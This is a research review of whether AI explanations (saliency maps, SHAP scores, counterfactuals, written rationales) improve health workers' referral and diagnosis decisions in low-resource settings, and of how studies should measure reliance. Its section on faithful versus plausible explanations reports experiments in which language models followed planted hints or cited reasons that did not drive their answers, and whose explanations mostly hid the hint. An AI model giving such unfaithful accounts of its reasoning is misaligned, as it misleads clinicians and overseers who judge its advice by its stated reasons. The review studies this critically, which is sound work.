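# Whether AI explanations improve health workers' decisions in low-resource settings

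## The workers, the tools and the kinds of explanation

In health care, explainable artificial intelligence means software that gives a health worker a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation, with some explanation of why. The explanation may be a coloured patch on an X-ray, a list of the symptoms that counted most, or a paragraph of text. Developers have built these tools for hospitals in rich countries and for village clinics, drug shops and rural health centres in Africa and Asia, where people with brief training often make decisions that doctors make elsewhere.

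In *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) call explainability critical to safe decisions in low-resource settings. They point out that a clinician in a well-equipped hospital who doubts a model's output can order another test or ask a subspecialist, while a clinician who has neither must weigh the output alone. Their inference is reasonable. However, the evidence they offer is that clinicians accept output more readily and have a higher opinion of it when they can understand it, which does not show that they make better decisions.

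### Who decides

Community health workers serve the village or neighbourhood they live in, usually after short training. India's accredited social health activists, or ASHAs, are local women who get 23 days of initial training, according to *Lived experiences in action*. They link families to the health system, promote immunisation and visit newborns at home. Much of their income comes from payments for particular tasks, such as bringing a woman to a health facility to give birth. Recruiters now ask for ten years of schooling, but *’[We] learned how to speak with love’* cites surveys in which 17% of ASHAs in Madhya Pradesh could not read a full sentence and 30% in Uttar Pradesh had low literacy. An AI explanation written as a paragraph on a phone screen is of little use to workers who have difficulty reading.

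Health workers' training varies widely. *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* (Couper, Ray and colleagues, 2018) reports that Nigeria's community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma. They spend up to half their time in clinics under supervision. Findings about them may not apply to workers with 23 days of training.

In Tanzania, many patients go first to a drug shop. The country has accredited more than 14,000 of these shops. *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* (Salim, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes their dispensers as an important part of triage. *Non-prescribed antibiotic dispensing practices for symptoms of urinary tract infection* reports that the dispensers have five weeks of training and may sell a limited range of antibiotics on prescription.

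Clinical officers are much closer to doctors. In Kenya they complete a three-year diploma and a year's internship, then diagnose, prescribe and perform minor surgery with considerable independence. People whom Couper and colleagues interviewed there thought the training prepared them for only half of what they met at work. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the OECD countries, and clinical officers often face hard cases with no senior colleague to consult, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A lone rural doctor knows more medicine than any of these workers but may be just as short of laboratory tests and specialists.

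Triage in a village means deciding whether to treat the patient on the spot, do a test, refer the patient to a better-equipped facility, or send the patient home with advice, rather than sorting patients by urgency as in a large hospital. The World Health Organization's *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014) sets out this decision for sick children in a chart. A community health worker refers a child urgently if there is any danger sign, such as convulsions or chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls inward as the child breathes in. A child with fast breathing but no danger sign gets five days of oral antibiotic at home and a follow-up visit after three days. Breathing counts as fast at 50 or more breaths a minute below the age of one, and 40 or more from one to five. A child with fever in a malaria area gets a rapid malaria test.

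The chart is suited to the worker's training as well as to the disease. It omits stridor, a harsh noise on breathing in, because recognising it takes more clinical training than community health workers have, according to *Predictive value of pulse oximetry for mortality in infants and children*. The line between treating and referring can also vary. Nsona, Golombe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the pneumonia treatment coverage among children under 5 years old*, set out a plan for village workers in one district of Malawi to treat chest indrawing themselves. Advice to refer can therefore be right in one district and unnecessary in the next. An unnecessary referral means a journey for the family and perhaps the loss of a day's wages.

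### What goes in and what comes out

Rule-based guideline apps put clinical charts such as WHO's on a phone. The worker enters the patient's symptoms, and the app follows a fixed decision tree to show the next step. Most digital decision tools in poorer countries apply guideline algorithms in this way, according to *Use of Technology to Support Health Care Providers Delivering Care*. Rwanda had given one to 1,500 community health workers by December 2024, but *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* warns that its fixed tree may miss unusual cases. These apps don't learn from data, and many people would not call them AI, but they are often what an AI system would replace or extend.

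Image readers and risk scores learn from data. An image reader takes a photograph, scan or X-ray and returns a label or a probability, such as the chance that a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis. A risk score uses findings such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the probability of an outcome, like a heart attack within ten years. Susanto and colleagues list image reading and risk prediction as the most common clinical tasks for AI.

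A language model can review a clinician's note and respond in prose, perhaps with a warning about a dose or a diagnosis the clinician has not considered. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* lists what the record must contain for AI Consult, a Kenyan tool of this kind: vital signs, history, examination, tests and prescriptions. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, caution that such fluent text can omit critical alternatives or convey unjustified certainty.

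Outbreak alert tools monitor populations, using case counts from many clinics and sometimes weather data or news reports. They warn when a district has more illness than expected, and a surveillance officer then decides whether to investigate.

### One child, six explanations

In an invented case, a mother brings in an 18-month-old girl with a cough and two days of fever. The health worker counts 52 breaths a minute and sees the girl's lower chest pull in. The tool's advice is "refer", which agrees with the WHO chart because this chest indrawing is a danger sign. The screen could show quite different explanations below this advice.

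| Kind of explanation | What the screen shows under "refer" |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | The girl's chest X-ray with a red patch over the lower right lung |
| Feature attribution | Average child: 12% risk of severe illness. Breathing rate +26 points, chest indrawing +21, fever +5, age −2. This child: 62% |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier children of about her age with similar signs, two of whom needed oxygen in hospital |
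| Counterfactual | "If the breathing rate were below 44, the advice would be to treat at home." |
| Written rationale | "Fever, fast breathing and chest indrawing together suggest pneumonia. A health facility can measure her oxygen level and watch her overnight." |
| Cited guideline step | "Chest indrawing is a danger sign: refer urgently", with the page of the chart |

A saliency map needs an image, so for that row the girl has to be in a health centre with an X-ray machine. *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* describes the usual methods, which colour the parts of the image that most affected the output. The red patch shows the location, but not whether the model responded to infected lung, a shadow or a fault in the film.

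Feature attribution often uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each finding changed the model's output for a particular patient. A positive score means the finding raised the predicted probability. Together, the scores in the table account for the increase from 12% for an average child to 62% for this one. The scores describe how the model calculated its prediction, so a large score doesn't prove that the finding matters medically.

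*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* describes a counterfactual as the smallest change to the patient that would have changed the output. In the table's example, the model would have kept the girl at home if she had been taking 43 breaths a minute, but she needs referral at any breathing rate because her chest draws in. This should alarm a worker who knows the chart, since the model gave the right advice for a reason that will lead to wrong advice for some other child. The same explanation could teach a false rule to a worker who does not know the chart.

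The written rationale and the cited step are easier to use at the bedside because the worker can check the child's chest for the stated sign. But even when the sign is there, the explanation may be wrong about how the software reached its advice.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the advice, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. In a rule-based app, the cited step is always faithful because the software applied that rule. A language model might print the same line after deciding on "refer" in some other way, and the worker would see no difference.

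Researchers who cannot inspect a model's internal workings test for faithfulness by changing the input. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions from a benchmark of medical licensing problems and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the model's answer, but removing the facial features, which the model had also listed among its reasons, did not. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

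That figure probably overstates the problem. A child with convulsions and chest indrawing needs referral for either sign alone, so deleting either one would not change the advice, and the test would count neither as a cause. Such redundancy may help explain the same experiment's odd finding that the cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%).

Planted hints give cleaner evidence because the experimenters know what they added. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 exam questions and added to each a line naming a wrong option as correct. Three commercial models from 2025 chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while about half of Claude's did. The equivalent in a clinic is the diagnosis the health worker has already typed into the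 note. But both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and it is not known how often the same thing happens with real patient notes.

### Following advice, rightly and wrongly

Appropriate reliance means following a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The feverish girl needed a referral, so a worker who followed advice to treat her at home would be overrelying on the tool, and one who was advised to refer her but sent her home with antibiotics would be underrelying on it.

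*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes these terms from trust, which is an attitude. People can distrust a tool and follow it anyway because they have nothing else. Agreement, the share of cases in which the worker's final decision matches the advice, reveals little by itself because it rises whether the advice workers accept is good or bad.

Appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, which improves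 the score whenever most of the advice is right.

### Advice, explanation and patients

Three questions need separate comparisons: whether the advice helps, whether the explanation adds anything to it, and whether patients gain. To test the advice, a researcher compares workers who have it with workers who decide alone. To test the explanation, the researcher gives both groups the same advice but gives only one group the reasons. To learn whether patients gain, the researcher checks afterwards who recovered.

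*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment that shows why the effect of an explanation should be measured separately from the effect of the advice. The 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's advice, and 88.5% with the advice and a saliency map. The advice alone accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, but researchers who compared only the first and last figures might have credited the whole gain to explainable AI. The experiment did not measure effects on patients.

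Salim and colleagues gave eight Tanzanian dispensers ten vignettes each on a tablet. The tablet then showed advice, supposedly from an AI, that was picked at random from the answers the dispenser had not chosen and came with no reasons. The dispensers switched to the suggested answer 25% of the time, so some of them will follow unexplained advice. The study cannot show whether reasons would have made them more or less willing to switch, because none of them saw any. It also cannot show whether good advice would help, because the advice was random. Salim and colleagues suggest comparing tools with and without explanations next.

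A trial that gives whole clinics a tool and then counts recoveries can show whether patients benefit from the package. It cannot show whether the explanations contributed unless some clinics get the advice without them. Even a better decision may not help the patient. The feverish girl gains nothing from a correct referral if her parents cannot pay for the journey. Susanto and colleagues give the starker example of a tool that sorts stroke patients well enough to decide who should travel by air ambulance, in a region that has no helicopters.

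## How to tell a better decision from agreement with the model

Suppose a health worker sees 100 sick children and must decide whether to refer each one. The worker alone would be right in 60 cases and the model in 80. Both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 40, where the model is right 30 times and the worker 10 times. The worker gives a first answer, sees the model's advice and then gives a final answer. If the advice matches the first answer, the worker doesn't change it.

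The table uses hypothetical numbers to compare three versions of the tool. One shows only the advice. Another adds a persuasive explanation, which makes the worker switch more often whether the advice is right or wrong. The third adds a discerning explanation, which helps the worker tell right advice from wrong.

| | Worker alone | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Discerning explanation | Model alone |
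|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice, out of 30 | – | 15 | 18 | 20 | – |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of 10 | – | 5 | 9 | 2 | – |
| Right final decisions, out of 100 | 60 | 70 | 69 | 78 | 80 |
| Agreement with the model | 60% | 80% | 87% | 82% | 100% |

The persuasive explanation produces the highest agreement of the three, so a team that measured only agreement would choose it, but it also produces the fewest right decisions. Compared with advice alone, it leads the worker to accept right advice in three more cases and wrong advice in four more, a net loss of one right decision.

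None of the three versions does as well as the model alone. Even a worker who spotted all ten pieces of wrong advice would have to accept more than 20 of the 30 correct pieces to beat it. A clinic would still need the worker to count breaths and look at the child's chest for the model. But to show that worker and model together do better than either alone, a study has to compare them with the model alone as well as with the worker alone.

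Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how widely accuracy can vary at a given level of agreement. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the worker agrees with it in 87, the worker rejects its advice 13 times. The worker is right in 93 cases if all the rejected advice was wrong, and in 67 if all of it was right. In general, when the percentage of agreement (A) is higher than the model's percentage accuracy (M), the percentage of right decisions can be anywhere from A + M − 100 to 100 + M − A. With the persuasive explanation, the worker was right in 69 cases, near the bottom of the range, because 12 of the 13 rejections were of right advice. A worker who rejected 13 pieces of advice at random would be right in about 72 cases on average.

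Accuracy alone can also mislead. In another example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice follow it half the time and are right half the time. One explanation cuts the share of advice they follow to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. A researcher who saw only the accuracy would judge the two explanations equally good. Yet people who follow 90% of the advice are at greater risk of error if the model gets worse, which may happen when a clinic's patients differ from those it was trained on.

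### Two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, replace agreement with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the worker adopts the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the worker keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

With advice alone, both rates in the table are 50% (15 of 30 and 5 of 10). The persuasive explanation raises AI reliance to 60% but cuts self-reliance to 10%. The discerning explanation raises them to 67% and 80%. Since the worker and the model start out both right in 50 cases, the number of right final decisions is

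50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance).

The formula shows why a persuasive explanation can improve accuracy in one study and reduce it in another. If the model were right in 35 of the 40 disagreements instead of 30, the same change in the two rates would gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 2. Accuracy would improve because workers would receive less wrong advice, even though they would be no better at resisting it.

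Researchers can't calculate either rate without the worker's first answer. If a worker ends up with the same wrong answer as the model, they have to know whether the worker switched from a right answer because of the model or would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethical as well as statistical.

The rates leave out the 60 cases in which the worker and the model agree from the start. In ten of these, both are wrong. An explanation that sounds sensible may make the worker surer of the wrong answer, while a plainly bad one may lead the worker to reconsider. Researchers should count these cases separately.

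In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's advice, and half also saw which words had influenced it. The explanation raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without the explanation and 69% with it. They conclude that the explanation did more than make people follow advice more often. That conclusion is too confident, because the uncertainty in their figures means self-reliance could have fallen by about ten points.

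A persuasive pattern occurs in experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing similar examples had 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features mattered. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than among people who saw no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the two rates moved in opposite directions, which a single score would not have shown.

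The most direct check is whether an explanation increases how often people follow right advice more than it increases how often they follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no measurable difference between the two effects.

Studies can use different names for the same behavior, so readers who compare them also need to check how each measure is defined. Raees and Papangelis show in their review that when a worker changes a wrong first answer to follow correct AI advice, this counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. They find little research on whether these measures are valid outside the fields in which they were developed.

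### Where the losses come from and what they cost

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from what an ideally rational decision-maker could achieve with the same information. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. In the table, the reliance level is 50% with advice alone (20 of 40), 67.5% with the persuasive explanation and 55% with the discerning one.

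They then set a floor and a ceiling. The floor, or rational baseline, is the higher of the worker's score alone and the model's score alone, which is 80 here. The ceiling, or rational benchmark, is the score from making the best possible choice between the two answers in every case. If the available information is enough to settle all 40 disagreements, the ceiling is 90, because both answers are wrong in the other ten cases. The ideal reliance level is then 75%, or 30 of the 40 disagreements.

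The gap between the ceiling and the worker's score has two parts. Reliance loss is what the worker would lose by switching too often or too rarely, even if every switch were well chosen. Discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could reach with the worker's number of switches.

| | Switches | Best score with that many switches | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
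|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 20 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 27 | 87 | 69 | 3 | 18 |
| Discerning explanation | 22 | 82 | 78 | 8 | 4 |

The losses here are measured in cases. Guo and colleagues also divide them by the gap between floor and ceiling, ten cases in this example, to compare different tasks. The persuasive explanation nearly removes the reliance loss by bringing the worker's number of switches close to the ideal 30, but it almost doubles the discrimination loss. A trainer who saw only the low score might urge workers to trust the tool more, when the actual problem is that they cannot tell which advice to trust.

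Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with a model's help. People lost performance mostly by following the model on the wrong questions. They also followed it too often, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was an effect of the explanations, but this lowered their performance very little.

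The main weakness of this method is that the ceiling is uncertain. If nothing in a child's signs or the model's output indicates whether the worker or the model is right, a rational worker would follow the model in all 40 disagreements and score 80, which is also the floor. The true ceiling is between 80 and 90. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit for the ceiling by treating every case as if its details revealed the correct answer, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

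The method does have an advantage for referral decisions, because a researcher can weight mistakes by the harm they do. A missed referral, which may lead to a child's death, is worse than a needless journey. Suppose a needless journey counts as 1 and a missed referral as k. For a child whose probability of severe illness is p, the expected harm is p × k from treatment at home and 1 − p from referral, so referral is better when p is above 1/(1 + k). If k is 10, the worker should refer any child with more than about a 9% chance of severe illness, even though most of those children will turn out not to have needed the journey.

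The explanation that leaves more mistakes can still be the better choice if its mistakes are less serious. In the 100 cases, the discerning explanation leaves 22 mistakes and the persuasive one 31. Suppose that 12 of the 22 are sick children sent home, but only 6 of the 31, because this model's errors are nearly all needless referrals. If a missed referral is 10 times as bad as a needless one (k = 10), the weighted total is 12 × 10 + 10 = 130 for the discerning explanation and 6 × 10 + 25 = 85 for the persuasive one. The persuasive explanation is the better choice when k is above 2.5. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of mistake separately and set k before they see the results, preferably with people who know what the journey involves.

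### Who decides what was right

Accuracy, reliance rates and costs all depend on a reference standard, and studies in low-resource settings often have to use a weak one.

The cheapest check is a panel of physicians who read the worker's notes remotely. They can detect bad reasoning from the recorded findings, such as antibiotics for a child whose note describes a simple cold, but not a finding that the worker missed. If nobody lifted the shirt of the feverish girl with the cough, her note will not mention her chest indrawing. A model that reads the note may then advise treatment at home, and a remote reviewer may well agree, so the study would record the worker's wrong decision as a success. In Nigerian clinics, remote reviewers reached different conclusions from physicians who had examined the patients.

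A physician who examines the patient can find a sign the worker missed. The examination has to take place soon after the worker's, before the illness changes, and the physician should not know the worker's decision or the model's output. This is much better evidence, but physicians also make mistakes. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) reports that health providers in several countries typically reached the correct diagnosis less than half the time when researchers tested them on cases with a known diagnosis. Two independent examinations, with a third physician to settle disagreements, would give a more reliable standard.

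Laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's clinical opinion. A malaria test or a sputum test for tuberculosis can show that an experienced physician was wrong. However, a diagnosis is only part of what the worker must decide, since a child with malaria may or may not need a hospital. Researchers must also test the patients whom the worker sent home, because testing only referred patients would leave the missed referrals uncounted.

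Patient outcomes are the most informative measure because they show whether better decisions led to better health, but they are a poor guide to individual decisions. The feverish girl might recover after a worker wrongly sent her home, or die after a correct referral. Averaging out this luck requires comparing large groups, especially because serious outcomes are uncommon in primary care, as a trial in Kenya found. A good study would therefore use examinations or tests to score the decisions and also follow the patients.

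### What workers know and what they do

Researchers can also be sure of the right answer by writing the case themselves. In the standardised-patient method, they train local people to present the same illness to many health providers, who do not know which of their patients are part of the study. The economist Jishnu Das, one of Kwan's co-authors, has helped run such studies in India, China, Kenya and South Africa. In Nairobi, a provider mistook a heart attack for pneumonia, gave antibiotics and did not give aspirin. The provider had misdiagnosed, undertreated and overtreated the patient in one visit, but someone who read the record afterwards would have seen a reasonable treatment for pneumonia.

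Standardised patients also show how far providers' practice falls short of their knowledge, a difference researchers call the know-do gap. In Delhi and rural China, researchers returned to the same providers some weeks after the disguised visits, gave them a vignette (a written case with the same symptoms of tuberculosis) and asked what they would do. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers chose a chest X-ray or sputum test more often for the vignette than for the patient, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. They also gave the patients more unnecessary medicines than they said they would.

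The Chinese figures matter here because the providers were village and township doctors, who are similar to the health workers AI tools are meant to help. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that they managed 81% of vignettes correctly, but only about 36% of standardised patients. Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of this 45-point gap. Possible causes include lack of time, the price of a test and patients who expect to leave with medicine, but the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

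The gap also exists among community-level workers. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* compared what Ethiopian health extension workers knew about childhood illness with what they did. While 76% knew that cough or fast breathing is a sign of pneumonia, only 47% asked about cough or difficulty breathing. For a set of pneumonia signs, 36% had good knowledge and 20% made the assessment. The difference was smaller for chest indrawing, at 35% and 29%, and could be due to chance. Many of these workers lacked good knowledge of the signs, so better information might help them more than it would help the Chinese doctors.

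Most experiments on AI explanations use vignettes or stored images, and the know-do gap makes their results hard to apply to a clinic. A tool that reminded the Chinese doctors to order a sputum test could correct at most 19% of their decisions on vignettes, but up to 64% with patients. Its actual effect with patients would depend on why the doctors had not ordered the test. A reminder with a reason might work well if they forgot, but it would not help if the patient could not pay.

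Vignettes also supply findings that a worker in a clinic would have to gather. A participant who reads "lower chest wall draws in" does not have to undress a crying child to see it. In a clinic, an explanation that names chest indrawing might prompt the worker to look for it. This could be the explanation's most useful effect, but a study cannot measure it with a vignette that already states the sign. On the other hand, a participant paid to sit with a tablet may read an explanation that a worker with a long queue would skip.

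Standardised patients solve only part of this problem. Kwan and colleagues note that these actors cannot present illnesses with visible physical signs, which rules out the girl's chest indrawing, and that researchers have tested the method only for single visits. Their training also makes the actors describe symptoms more clearly than many patients do. The method suits cases such as an adult with a long-standing cough or chest pain, and researchers have used it for childhood diarrhoea with and without a child present. Training the actors and setting up the study are expensive, though Kwan and colleagues find that in large samples the total cost is about the same as for other methods.

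### A design that isolates the explanation

A study that can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice needs four groups of workers, all with the same cases:

| Group | What the worker sees after giving a first answer |
|---|---|
| No AI | The case again, with a chance to reconsider |
| Advice alone | "Refer" |
| Advice with explanation | "Refer", with the tool's actual reasons for this child |
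| Advice with uninformative explanation | "Refer", with text of the same length that would fit any child |

The workers without AI also need a second look at each case, because people sometimes correct themselves when asked again. Adding an explanation may have some effect simply because giving a reason makes the tool look more competent. The uninformative explanation measures this effect. For the feverish girl, it might read, "The system compared this child's recorded findings with those of many earlier patients." The contents of the real explanation have helped only if it leads to better decisions than the uninformative one.

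Lai and Tan made this last comparison in an experiment, later reanalysed by Guo and colleagues, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. People shown the model's label with a heatmap that coloured words at random accepted the label more often than people shown the label alone, and they were also more accurate. The random colours cannot have taught them anything about the reviews. The model was much better than they were at the task, so anything that led them to accept more of its answers improved their scores. People shown the genuine heatmap did better still. Without the random heatmap, Lai and Tan could not have known how much of that group's improvement came from the genuine heatmap's contents.

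The design requires every worker to give a first answer before seeing the model's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real tools show their advice immediately. The evidence on how much the order matters is mixed. In one medical study, clinicians performed better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment, but in an online experiment on predicting re-arrest, the order made no clear difference to accuracy. Researchers could test for an effect by showing the advice immediately to a randomly chosen group of workers and comparing their final accuracy with that of the others.

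A study can measure whether workers resist wrong advice only if some of the advice is wrong. Real models give wrong advice too rarely for a small study, so researchers add seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong answers. They should do this only with vignettes or standardised patients, because the errors could harm real patients. Standardised patients also need protection from harmful drugs and procedures. Researchers should tell the workers afterwards which advice was wrong so that they don't learn a false rule.

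The errors shown to participants should resemble the model's real ones and come with the explanations it would give for them. Salim and colleagues gave Tanzanian dispensers random suggestions, which was a reasonable way to test whether workers follow advice blindly, but random errors may be easier to spot than a trained model's mistakes. The error rate matters too. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but chose the cases so that half its advice was wrong. This made the experiment efficient, but people who see so many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be of the real tool.

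Researchers should randomly assign each worker to see explanations for all cases or for none. A worker who has read 20 explanations may learn a rule about chest indrawing and apply it to later cases shown without explanations. Assigning by worker prevents this, but the study needs more people.

### How many workers the study needs

Suppose that workers with advice alone keep a right first answer against wrong advice 50% of the time, as in the 100-case table, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65%. By the usual standards, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

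n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between a rise and a fall, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 167 includes only decisions where the advice was wrong and the first answer was right. These make up 10% of all cases in the table, so each group would need about 1,670 cases.

That figure assumes that every decision is independent, but some workers change their minds more readily than others. The intracluster correlation measures how alike one worker's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different workers, and 1 if they are identical. If it is 0.1 and each worker makes five relevant decisions, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group then needs 234 relevant decisions, or about 47 workers, which makes 188 workers across all four groups.

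Each worker would have to judge about 50 cases to encounter five in which the advice was wrong and the worker's first answer was right. If researchers added errors so that half the advice was wrong, 20 cases would be enough, but workers might become unusually suspicious. A smaller effect is much harder to detect. To find a rise from 50% to 57.5%, each group would need about 690 relevant decisions, before allowing for clustering.

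A pilot with ten workers can show that people understand the screen or find the wording confusing. If it finds no increase in overreliance, that is very weak evidence that there was none.

### What existing studies measure

Researchers seldom measure how often health professionals agree with wrong advice from AI. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a preprint by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals made decisions with AI and which tested some factor that might change the results. Of these, 33 measured performance, usually as the percentage of right decisions, and 18 measured what the professionals did with the advice. Among those 18, eight measured agreement with the model, seven measured whether people changed their decisions, and only two measured agreement with wrong advice.

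More studies could have done so, because 13 of the 45 analysed right and wrong advice separately in some way. The typical study was also large enough to be useful, since half the studies had 86 participants or more, close to the 94 needed to compare two groups under the assumptions above. But many lacked enough wrong advice or a record of first answers.

Thirteen of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the advice was wrong. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, and some of those that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Still, it doesn't support the assumption that clinicians generally decide better when they see explanations.

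In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) review a broader set of studies and report more favourable results. Of their 140 studies, 121 reported positive results, and 38 of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty reported that these improved understanding and diagnostic accuracy. Some of the 53 also found that explanations added to mental effort or encouraged overreliance. Strong, Rogers and colleagues caution against treating the share of positive studies as an estimate of clinical benefit, because the studies measured outcomes as different as speed, user acceptance and accuracy. The 13 performance comparisons collected by Jackson and colleagues are better evidence on explanations, since all of them measured decisions and had a reasonable number of participants.

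Of the 140 studies, 57 examined trust. Forty-one measured how much people said they trusted the tool, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the advice, and six measured whether trust matched the tool's accuracy. Some used several methods. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how well the AI did by itself. Few studies followed patients, and even among the 26 on treatment decisions, only four used patients' clinical outcomes to judge whether the tool worked.

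The mix of participants also makes these results harder to apply to a village clinic. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 42 recruited fully qualified physicians, 24 recruited physicians in training, and three included nurses. The review's list of participants includes no community health workers or clinical officers.

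## When an explanation should help, in theory and in laboratory tests

Explanations should help most when the health worker can check something that the software cannot. Suppose a tool advises referral for the feverish girl and gives chest indrawing as the reason. The worker can lift her shirt and look. If her lower chest pulls in, the WHO chart calls for referral. If it doesn't, the worker has found an error that the advice alone would not have revealed. The check takes a few seconds and needs no laboratory or specialist, so it should be most useful in places that have neither.

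### Rules that assume someone will check

US regulators rely on this kind of check. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software the law treats as a medical device. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals must be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

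To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including any input that is missing or unexpected. Much of this information describes the tool in general rather than why it gave a particular piece of advice. Developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, which can show that clinicians understand the screen but not that they reject wrong advice.

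The guidance also limits when the assumption applies. Software for critical, urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for a review. National Law Review reports that this rule about time pressure was new in the 2026 revision. In FDA's examples of software that qualifies, users have enough training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. Software that reads medical images fails a separate criterion, so adding a saliency map cannot exempt it. American guidance doesn't bind clinics in Kenya or India, but a village worker with 23 days of training and a convulsing child to treat has far less training and time than the users it describes.

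WHO supports explanations as part of its ethical guidance. Down To Earth's *Rapid adoption of AI-driven models underscores need to weigh out their benefits* lists WHO's six principles for AI in health, one of which is to "ensure transparency, explainability, and intelligibility". According to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), WHO's current policy is based on its 2021 guidance on ethics, a 2023 publication on regulation and 2025 guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. The principle of explainability can be justified without evidence that explanations improve decisions, because a mother may deserve to know why a worker is sending her child to hospital even if the explanation did not improve the worker's decision. The American exemption is harder to defend without such evidence, because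 it is based on the assumption that professionals will judge the advice for themselves.

### Whether reasons can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), doubt that explanations can help clinicians judge a model's advice about a single patient. They accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but argue that clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation for one patient makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. A worker who already suspects pneumonia will find a red patch over the girl's right lung convincing, whatever the model responded to in that area. Such critics would rather justify the advice by testing the whole tool thoroughly on varied groups of patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and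 colleagues, 2025) summarises this argument and replies to it.

A study that compared saliency maps with human experts on chest X-rays supports the argument for images. Applied Radiology's *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work* quotes one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, who concluded that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

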